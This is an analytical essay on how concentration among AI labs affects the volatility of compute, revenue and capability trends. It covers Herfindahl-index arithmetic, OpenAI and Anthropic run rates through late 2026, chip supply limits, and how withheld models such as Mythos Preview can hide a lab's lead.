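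The largest laboratory would also account for 98% of the variance, compared with 36% at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have had to lose 70% of its compute to cut the group's total by a fifth, while a laboratory with 80% of the total would have to lose only a quarter of its compute.

These estimates are rough. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts into chips using Nvidia's sales. The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo about the company by its rival OpenAI. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main difficulty is guessing how much of the parent company's compute goes to the laboratory, and the assumed share for Meta ranges from a third to four fifths. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, the intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of simulated estimates, so their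 accuracy depends on these assumptions.

The Herfindahl index (H) is much less uncertain than the estimates behind it. Putting Google DeepMind at the top of its interval and the other four laboratories at the bottom of theirs raises H to only 0.28, equivalent to about 3.6 laboratories of equal size. H can't fall below 0.20 for a group of five. The shares have also been fairly stable so far, since the medians for the end of 2024 give almost the same index.

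Total world compute averages over more actors than the five laboratories' compute does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five laboratories together probably use less than half of the world total, which it puts at 16 million H100-equivalents if new chips take three months to install. If nobody else had a large share, H for the world would be about 0.03, equivalent to roughly 30 equal users. But the laboratories' share is rising.

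### When one cause hits every laboratory

All these figures assume that the laboratories' surprises are independent. If every pair of laboratories has the same correlation ρ instead, the volatility of the total becomes

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)

However many actors there are, it then can't fall below σ√ρ. A correlation of 0.5 already removes most of the benefit of having five laboratories:

| Shares | H | Volatility if independent | Volatility if ρ = 0.5 |
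|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal laboratories | 0.20 | 0.45σ | 0.77σ |
| Medians for December 2025 | 0.22 | 0.47σ | 0.78σ |
| One with 80%, four with 5% | 0.65 | 0.81σ | 0.91σ |
| One laboratory | 1.00 | σ | σ |

The value of 0.5 is only illustrative, because each laboratory has too few yearly estimates to measure the real correlation. The real correlation is probably well above the 0.02 to 0.07 that Gabaix found between the growth rates of large American firms. Those firms sell cars, groceries and computers, while AI laboratories make similar products and depend on the same few suppliers. In early 2025, according to Epoch AI, overheating reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 servers by months. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. SpaceX rents one of its data centres, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

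Shared shocks make the total more volatile, but they also reduce how much volatility concentration adds. Moving from the present shares to one laboratory with an 80% share raises volatility by 71% if the laboratories' surprises are independent, but by only 16% if their correlation, ρ, is 0.5. Past variation in the total already includes the effect of shared shocks, so a forecaster who has measured it mainly needs to add the shocks specific to the dominant laboratory.

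Actors' decisions can also be negatively correlated. When chipmakers can't produce more chips this year, any extra chips one laboratory buys leave fewer for the others, so concentration among the buyers doesn't change the total number sold in the short run.

### The best of five

A frontier trend follows the best result, so it doesn't average anything. Suppose each laboratory's best score at some date is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of n draws falls below a value x only if all n do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability for one draw. This gives the following values:

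| Laboratories | Expected best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |

A frontier with five laboratories is therefore higher than a frontier with one, and about a third less variable. The other four laboratories protect it mainly against bad luck, because one laboratory does worse than expected half the time, but all five do so at once only one time in 32.

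The capability index ECI can be used to express this in months of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of a laboratory's best score is 3 ECI points. The best of five laboratories would then score, on average, about 3.5 points above the expected score of a single laboratory. The index gained 15 points a year up to the end of 2025, and at that rate losing four of the five at random would set the frontier back by just under three months. The standard deviation of the frontier would rise from 2 points to 3, but its slope would stay the same unless the remaining laboratory changed its pace.

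In reality the survivor would probably be the strongest laboratory, so the setback would be smaller. But when one laboratory is far ahead, its rivals already do little to steady the frontier. If its expected score is three standard deviations above that of four equal rivals, it sets the record about 95% of the time. A chart would still show five companies, but the frontier would vary almost as much as the leader's own scores.

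Shared shocks also weaken the protection. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of five falls from 1.16 to 0.82, and its standard deviation rises from 0.67 to 0.85.

### What keeps AI trends smooth

If the five laboratories' surprises were independent, averaging would remove about half of the individual noise from their total and about a third from the frontier. Yet several AI trends have been steadier than this would suggest. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, which Bogaart and colleagues report is in line with an earlier projection. By the medians above, compute at all five laboratories grew between threefold and sixfold in 2025.

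The true differences in growth may be smaller or larger than those medians imply. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending, puts its compute at the end of 2024 about 30% higher than the figure in the table's growth column. Spending data for 2026 show similar growth rates. Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

One likely reason is that every laboratory's progress depends heavily on compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the model. The top model was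 Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first part of the period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them, which alone accounts for more than the whole gain in score. Shared progress and OpenAI's methods added a little, but GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually inefficiently for an OpenAI model of its time, which cancelled part of the gain.

The compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, and the analysis excludes models trained to reason at length, which have led the field since. The evidence still suggests that a steady supply of compute can keep progress at the frontier fairly steady whichever company leads. A dominant laboratory would buy chips from the same manufacturers, so the supply of compute would still smooth the trend to some extent. But that laboratory's management alone would decide how much of the compute to spend on training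 the largest model.

Imitation also smooths progress at the frontier, because a close follower can take over when the leader slows down. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. But imitation would probably fail if compute became extremely concentrated. A follower with 5% of the compute might copy a leader's methods and still be unable to train a model of the same size. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to rapidly growing compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. They also find large differences in efficiency between developers, which suggests that methods spread more slowly than people often assume.

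One laboratory with many research teams could produce a steady trend without rivals, because its small improvements average out. If a year's progress is the sum of 100 independent improvements with equal expected gains, and the standard deviation of each is as large as its expected gain, the year's total has a standard deviation of only 10% of its expected value.

Individual models are much less predictable than this sum suggests. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for compute, release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from specialised models, fine-tuning and changes in a company's methods over time. A laboratory can also reduce the effect of this spread on the frontier by training several models and releasing the best, which partly makes up for a lack of rivals.

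Averaging protects a large company only to the extent that its teams are independent. If they were fully independent, the company's volatility would fall with the square root of its size. The evidence Gabaix reviews suggests that it falls with the sixth root at most, and perhaps not at all, because a strike or a decision by the chief executive affects every team. If AI laboratories behave like other large firms, merging five equal, independent ones, each with volatility σ, would raise the volatility of their total from 0.45σ to between 0.76σ and σ.

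## What happens to a total when its fastest-growing firm becomes most of it?

The averaging formulas assume that every firm has the same expected growth rate. AI firms don't, so a total's growth can speed up even when no firm's growth does, because the fastest-growing firm makes up more of the total each year. This effect fades once that firm makes up most of the total. After that, anything that slows the firm, such as a shortage of chips or customers, also slows the total.

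### A total that speeds up by itself

Suppose firm i has a share sᵢ of total revenue and grows at a constant rate gᵢ. The algebra is simplest with continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples, so 3.5-fold growth is ln 3.5 = 1.25 and tenfold growth is ln 10 = 2.30. The growth rate of the total, G, is the average of the firms' rates, with each firm counting in proportion to its share:

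G = Σ sᵢgᵢ

A firm that grows faster than the total gains share at the rate sᵢ(gᵢ − G), and a slower firm loses it. G therefore changes at the rate

dG/dt = Σ gᵢ × sᵢ(gᵢ − G) = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)²

The two sums are equal because gains and losses of share cancel out, so subtracting G from the first gᵢ makes no difference. The second sum is the variance of growth rates across firms. A variance can't be negative, so the total's growth rate keeps rising as long as any two firms grow at different constant rates, and its line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. The biologist Ronald Fisher published a similar result for natural selection in 1930, with fitness in place of growth.

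The table works this out for two firms, one growing 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold.

| Fast firm's share | Total's growth rate at that moment | Total's growth over the next year | Fast firm's share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9-fold a year | 4.2-fold | 24% |
| 25% | 4.6-fold a year | 5.1-fold | 49% |
| 50% | 5.9-fold a year | 6.8-fold | 74% |
| 75% | 7.7-fold a year | 8.4-fold | 90% |
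| 90% | 9.0-fold a year | 9.4-fold | 96% |

If the fast firm starts with 10% of the total, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold, 8.2-fold and 9.2-fold in the next four. Annual growth levels off at tenfold, and most of the acceleration is over within five years. An analyst who saw only the total would call this superexponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate rises, and might extend the acceleration past that limit.

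When the firms' own growth rates change too, the formula needs another term:

dG/dt = Σ sᵢ(dgᵢ/dt) + Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)²

The first sum measures acceleration or slowdown within the firms, and the second is the mix effect. Because the mix effect is never negative, it can hide a slowdown. If the two firms start the year with equal shares, the total can be growing as fast at the end of the year as at the start, even though the fast firm has slowed from tenfold to 7.8-fold growth and the other from 3.5-fold to 2.7-fold.

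The fast firm also runs out of rivals' business to take. A firm can outgrow its market only by gaining share, and its share can't pass 100%. A firm with 20% of the market can still grow fivefold relative to the total, but one with 80% can grow only 1.25-fold.

### OpenAI and Anthropic up to August 2026

Todd used this reasoning in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* to interpret the combined revenue of the leading AI companies. The total excludes Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share was pulling the total's growth rate towards tenfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it made up most of the total, or slow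 to OpenAI's rate because it had no more market share to take.

The run rates that the companies or their investors have disclosed can be used to check how much the mix explains. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the start and end of 2025 and puts the two companies' combined total at $30 billion at the end of that year. Epoch AI reports Anthropic's figure for March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports the one for May. The later figures come from filings and press reports.

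| Date | Anthropic, $ billion | OpenAI, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 | about 5 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 21 |
| End of March 2026 | 30 | – |
| May 2026 | 47 | – |
| End of July (Anthropic), August (OpenAI) | 65 | over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | about 71 | almost 50 |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about 50 |

OpenAI's first two figures are the combined total minus Anthropic's revenue, using Todd's growth rate to work back to the end of 2024. They imply that OpenAI grew 3.9-fold in 2025, up from threefold in 2024. If it had only tripled again, the total would have grown about 3.9-fold instead of 4.7-fold. Assuming Anthropic grew about as fast in both years, the mix effect therefore explains roughly half of the speed-up between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's own acceleration explains the rest.

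Anthropic's rising share of the total explains much less of the speed-up in early 2026. If one firm grows 3.5-fold and the other tenfold, the total grows eightfold only when the faster firm makes up 79% of it. Anthropic began the year with 30%, which would give 4.8-fold growth, and even a 50% share would give only 5.9-fold. Most of the acceleration therefore came from faster growth at Anthropic, which more than tripled its run rate in three months.

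By August, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI was $105 billion. If both companies had kept growing at their 2025 rates until the end of July, Anthropic would have reached $32 billion and OpenAI $46 billion, for a total of $79 billion. Anthropic's actual run rate was twice what its 2025 trend implied, while OpenAI's was slightly below its own trend.

You and Bye considered two interpretations of this growth. It could be a temporary spurt from coding agents, which became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. ChatGPT caused a similar spurt in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before slowing to threefold growth the next year. Alternatively, each new level of capability could open new markets, so that growth lasts longer than it did in earlier industries. Even then, it can't continue indefinitely. You and Bye calculate that at threefold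 a year, the two companies' revenue would match today's world economy in about six years. At tenfold a year, the rate Todd saw the total moving towards, it would take about three.

### The forecast meets the autumn

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to the second amendment to its share prospectus, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and cited in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to a source in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If it was also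 $50 billion in October, the two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion.

The next table extends the August total of $105 billion by three months under several assumptions.

| Assumed growth | Forecast for 31 October | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold a year, as in early 2026 | $177 billion | 35% too high |
| Anthropic tenfold, OpenAI 3.5-fold | $170 billion | 30% too high |
| 4.7-fold a year, as in 2025 | $155 billion | 18% too high |
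| 3.2-fold a year, as in 2024 | $140 billion | 7% too high |

Every forecast was too high, even the one based on the slowest earlier year. The total grew at a rate of only about 2.4-fold a year. Forecasting the companies separately, as the second forecast does, didn't help much because the error came from the growth rates, not the shares. Both companies grew by about 25% over the period. When firms grow equally fast, the variance in their growth rates is zero and so is the mix effect, so the slowdown was real at both companies.

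Todd's question therefore has a provisional answer. Anthropic's growth did fall to OpenAI's, but OpenAI was also growing more slowly than before.

Anthropic's slowdown began well before August. Its run rate more than tripled in the first three months of the year, roughly doubled in the next four, and grew by a quarter in the three after that. An analyst using a single average growth rate for the first seven months would have missed the slowdown. Quarterly revenue shows it a little later because each figure combines three months of sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and 47% in the third, to $17 billion.

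The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew more steadily than either company's own. Over August and September, Anthropic's run rate rose about 9%, while OpenAI's rose by almost a quarter. In October, Anthropic's rose 14% and OpenAI's hardly moved. The total grew about 7% a month in August and September and 8% in October. Customers moving between two close rivals would produce this pattern, although the OpenAI figures are too rounded to prove it.

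### Weak demand or too few chips

A growth rate can fall because customers want less, because prices drop, or because the seller can't serve everyone who wants to buy. Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

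Competition probably mattered more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slower quarter on models that users disliked and on a strong release from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that usage drops in the summer, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. October's 14% rise fits that expectation but is only one month, and Anthropic warns in its filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

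Anthropic also appears to have been short of chips. The company attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to computing capacity rented on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company with idle chips would have little reason to pay that premium.

OpenAI's case looks more like weak demand. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that customers had not increased their spending. The $50 billion run rate was about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a forecast of around $62 billion. To reach that from September's level, OpenAI would have had to grow at a rate of 3.8-fold a year, close to its rate in 2025, so its managers may have been extrapolating from that year's growth.

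Demand may still be growing despite two flat months. OpenAI says the run rate of its business with companies doubled in the third quarter. A better model could also win back customers.

Anthropic's future growth may depend partly on how many more large customers it can add. Ehsan reports that customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, about a twelvefold increase. Quarterly revenue rose by about the same factor, so much of the growth seems to have come from more customers reaching that level rather than from ever larger bills. You and Bye distinguish revenue growth due to better models from growth due to diffusion, the spread of existing models, and expect diffusion to slow significantly after a few years.

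### Two ways to count the same sale

Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates are not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules.

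In September, Axios and other outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI. This figure counted partner sales in full because investors wanted one they could compare with Anthropic's. An analyst who added it to the series would see OpenAI's revenue jump by about 75% between August and September and then fall by 29%, though neither change happened.

The choice of method also changes the shares. Anthropic had 62% of the combined run rate at the end of October on the reported figures, but 54% if OpenAI's run rate is put at $70 billion. Growth rates are affected less, because a constant difference in method cancels out when one month's revenue is divided by another's. They would be misleading if the proportion of sales made through partners changed or a company switched methods.

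The companies also calculate their run rates differently. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the two. OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a projection of usage, according to Landymore, but it declined to explain its calculation to Fortune. Anthropic's revenue under standard accounting was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualized, compared with a run rate of $81 billion a month later. Most of that gap would come from growth between the middle of the quarter and the end of October, and some from a strong October that may not last.

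Adding up revenue across the industry also counts some money twice, because the cloud provider's cut of Anthropic's sales appears in both companies' revenue. As Anthropic's share of the industry rises, so does the double counting, and the total seems to grow faster than customers' spending.

### From revenue to compute

Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year and its compute spending about fourfold, according to You. Both rates can hold only if each dollar of compute brings in 2.5 times as much revenue as the year before. In the third quarter of 2026, however, compute costs rose to 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. If they stay near that share, revenue can grow only as fast as compute spending.

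Better hardware and software let a laboratory serve more customers than its number of chips suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. However, competition may force the laboratory to pass on the savings as lower prices.

The supply of chips sets a harder limit, which Epoch AI described in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Both were adding compute faster than the world as a whole, whose stock had tripled in 2025. If the two laboratories start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold, their share after t years is

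share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The fastest-growing firm's share of the total doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five, leaving less than 20% for the rest of the world.

| Year | The two laboratories' share at the end | Growth in everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

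In the sixth year the laboratories would need more chips than exist. Well before that, everyone else would have to accept much slower growth, but Google, Meta and other buyers can bid against the laboratories for chips.

For revenue, each company grew at its own rate, and the mix effect sped up the total. In the compute scenario, the total grows at a fixed rate, so a faster-growing laboratory must take chips that others would have bought. If the two laboratories kept growing fourfold a year and everyone else 2.75-fold, growth in world supply would have to rise from threefold a year to about 3.5-fold after five years. Chipmakers might manage that if the laboratories' orders pay for enough new factories. Epoch AI treats this as an open question.

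How soon the laboratories reach 80% of the total depends heavily on the gap between their growth rate and the world's. If chip sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, the stock of chips will eventually grow at that rate too. If the world grows 2.5-fold a year and the laboratories still grow fourfold, they would reach 80% in three years. It would take nine years if the world grew threefold and the laboratories 3.5-fold.

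Including more laboratories brings the limit closer. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading laboratories together had about 38% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would have all of it in a little over three years.

### What it would cost to keep going

Once the laboratories use nearly all the world's AI compute, their use can grow only as fast as the supply. If annual growth drops from fourfold to threefold, their use increases ninefold over two years instead of sixteenfold. A forecast that extends the past growth in training compute beyond that point will therefore soon be far too high.

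Keeping the fourfold pace would require the whole industry to expand that fast. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper computing power. By its figures, the largest cloud companies' spending rose about 70% in 2025 while newly installed compute rose 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. At that rate of improvement, fourfold growth would require spending to rise roughly 2.5-fold a year. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $6 trillion in 2029, roughly 6% of today's world output.

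Bogaart and colleagues project that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, well short of the $1.54 trillion that a doubling would require. Epoch AI concludes that the fourfold pace could continue only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

In the same article, Josh You calls the estimates of laboratories' compute more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data, describes the five-year calculation as naive, and thinks there is too little evidence to draw stable trend lines. He also does not predict that progress would stop at the limit. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips could keep growing for years, newer chips would be better, and researchers could still train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

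A laboratory at the limit could also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between these uses, so the move could at most double its research compute, and only once. The company would also lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

The two laboratories may run short of money before they run short of chips to buy. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle, and Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. But Forlini cites reports that OpenAI was struggling in the autumn to complete a $20 billion funding round and expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, although a source told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI slows down while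 Anthropic doesn't, the two will reach the limit later, and Anthropic will account for more of their combined share.

### Who owns the chips

The companies that use the most AI compute mostly don't own it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

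Ownership is therefore already far more concentrated than use by the two laboratories, but it is changing more slowly. The rise from 63% to 71% means the five owners' stock grew about 23% a year faster than everyone else's. If that continued for five more years, their share would reach about 87%. These figures exclude some of the world's chips, so the true shares may be lower.

A forecaster needs both the chip owners' spending plans, which largely determine how many chips the world will have, and the laboratories' contracts, which determine how much of that supply each laboratory gets. A laboratory can raise its share quickly by renting chips that already exist, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. An analyst who saw only the jump in Anthropic's compute might mistake it for new construction.

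The difference between who owns chips and who uses them may narrow. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. If it moves its work there, the chips it now rents will become available to others, unless it keeps renting them.

### When one supplier has most of the users

The same arithmetic applies to the number of people who use AI, except that the supply of people is easier to estimate. Epoch AI counts around one billion users for OpenAI alone. The world has about eight billion people, so OpenAI's user count can double only three more times, however fast it has grown so far.

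A supplier can grow by taking users from its rivals or by attracting people who have never used AI, but only the newcomers add to the total. When a supplier is small, its growth may be a poor measure of adoption because it may be taking users from rivals. Once it has most of the users, its rivals have few left to lose, and its growth depends mainly on newcomers.

A large supplier can also distort the adoption curve when it slows down. Suppose one company has 80% of all users, and both it and its rivals double their users every year. If the company's growth then drops to 20% a year, perhaps because it limited its free version, growth in the total falls from 100% to 36%. If the rivals keep doubling, the total grows 44% the next year and 53% the year after, because the rivals make up a growing share of it. A chart of total growth would show a sharp drop and then a partial recovery, although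 the rivals never changed pace.

In practice, some of the people who left the large supplier would join its rivals, so the total would fall less. Company figures measure this poorly because a person who uses several products appears in each company's count. A survey that asks people whether they use any AI product counts each user once, and its result doesn't change when they switch products.

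## Would public data show that one lab had pulled ahead?

Outsiders can survey AI users and estimate a company's chips from its suppliers' sales, but they can't test a model until the lab releases it. Until then, public scores won't show any lead the model gives the lab, which may look level with its rivals or even behind them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic looked further behind than it was.

### How long a model stays on top

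OpenAI's GPT-4 led ECI, the index of general capability, for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to the end of June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the shorter leads to much fiercer competition.

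But these figures count models, not laboratories, and OpenAI often broke its own record. In a later version of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI had the top-scoring public model for all but about six weeks between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. Google led during those six weeks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI therefore held the record for more than 90% of those 21 months, although a typical model held it for less than two months.

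Some changes at the top were also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4, which had led for a year, by 0.3 points, and the 90% interval around each score is more than six points wide. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, but notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Since June 2026 the lead has moved back and forth between labs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. One version of the index puts it 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and a later version puts it 0.8 points ahead. OpenAI then led with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Bogaart and colleagues report that by 23 October Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1.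 In November, Fable 5.2 took a five-point lead.

Those five points are less certain than they look. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, and Astra's published score rose from 166 to 169 between Lee's analysis and November under the same model name. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The result also depends on the subject. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

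### What short stays can hide

A lead in points doesn't reliably show how long rivals will take to catch up. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 on the later version of the index, and the best model from any other laboratory, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. That 7.5-point gap was larger than Fable 5.2's in November 2026. Epoch AI measures the frontier as rising 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate rivals would have needed more than six months to close the gap. But the Chinese company DeepSeek closed more than half of it in five weeks with R1, and Google passed o1 in about three and a half months.

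Rivals caught up faster than the trend implied because they could follow a method that OpenAI had already shown to work. The trend's slope measures how fast the leaders find new improvements, and copying an existing one usually takes less time. The four-month lead that the same arithmetic gives Fable 5.2 could therefore be an overestimate, or an underestimate if Anthropic has something better that it hasn't released.

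We can infer little about the gaps between laboratories' internal models from short stays at the top. Suppose one laboratory is always nine months ahead of another but waits nine months before each release, while the second releases at once. Their public models would be equally capable, and the record would change hands with nearly every release. The record would also change often if no laboratory were ahead. If five equal laboratories each released a model every four months, with the releases evenly spaced, there would be a new leader about every 24 days.

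Anthropic's releases in spring 2026 show that the public ranking can mislead. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored four points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so Anthropic appeared to be more than three months behind. But Anthropic (2026) reported in the system card for Opus 4.8, the safety report it publishes with each model, that the new model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and withheld from the public. Twelve days after Opus 4.8, Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher. That gain would take four months at the frontier's usual pace, so Anthropic must have made some of it before it released Opus 4.8.

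### Mythos Preview against Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to companies in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from all public use. Anthropic feared that attackers could use it to break into almost any system.

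In the model's system card, Anthropic introduced its own version of ECI. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a company record, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted separate straight lines to the scores before and after it. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint.

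*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card's charts, lists the slopes behind those ratios in points a year. The last column of the table converts each fit into a lead over the earlier trend. The lead is the ratio minus one, multiplied by the number of months between the breakpoint and 7 April. This calculation assumes that the two lines meet at the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio | Lead over the old trend |
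|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 7 months |

The fits differ much more on the new pace than on the size of the jump. With the latest breakpoint, the new slope is calculated from the difference between the scores of two models released two months apart, so a single high score produces a very high annual rate. The jump is equivalent to four to seven months of progress in all three fits.

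Anthropic later used a simpler comparison, fitting one line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal scatter. An outsider who knew only about Anthropic's public models would have concluded in April that the company was on trend.

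Anthropic was five months ahead of its own trend, but its lead over other laboratories seems to have been only weeks. Mythos Preview scored about 4.5 points more than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index. If the same difference held on the public index, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160.4. That is roughly two points above the record at the time and one point below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released 16 days later. This estimate is crude because the two scales may not match.

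In cybersecurity the lead was probably longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judges Mythos Preview much better at this kind of work.

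At first many people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but Project Glasswing used a much stronger version from April. Others relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. The gap became clear only when harder tests appeared.

### Chance, catching up, compute or faster research

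Chance could explain part of the jump. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, its error bars were wide, and another reasonable choice of tests could raise or lower the score. Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend line, as we would expect after a lucky result, but it is a different model, so its score doesn't prove that Mythos Preview's was a fluke. The cybersecurity results also point to a real improvement. Chance is a better explanation for the 4.28 ratio than for the whole five months.

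Anthropic may also have been catching up. On the public index, Opus 4.5 was three points behind Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was about one point behind an OpenAI model released on the same day. A lab that is behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by adopting methods that already work at other labs. This would explain why a large jump on Anthropic's own chart moved the industry's frontier so little.

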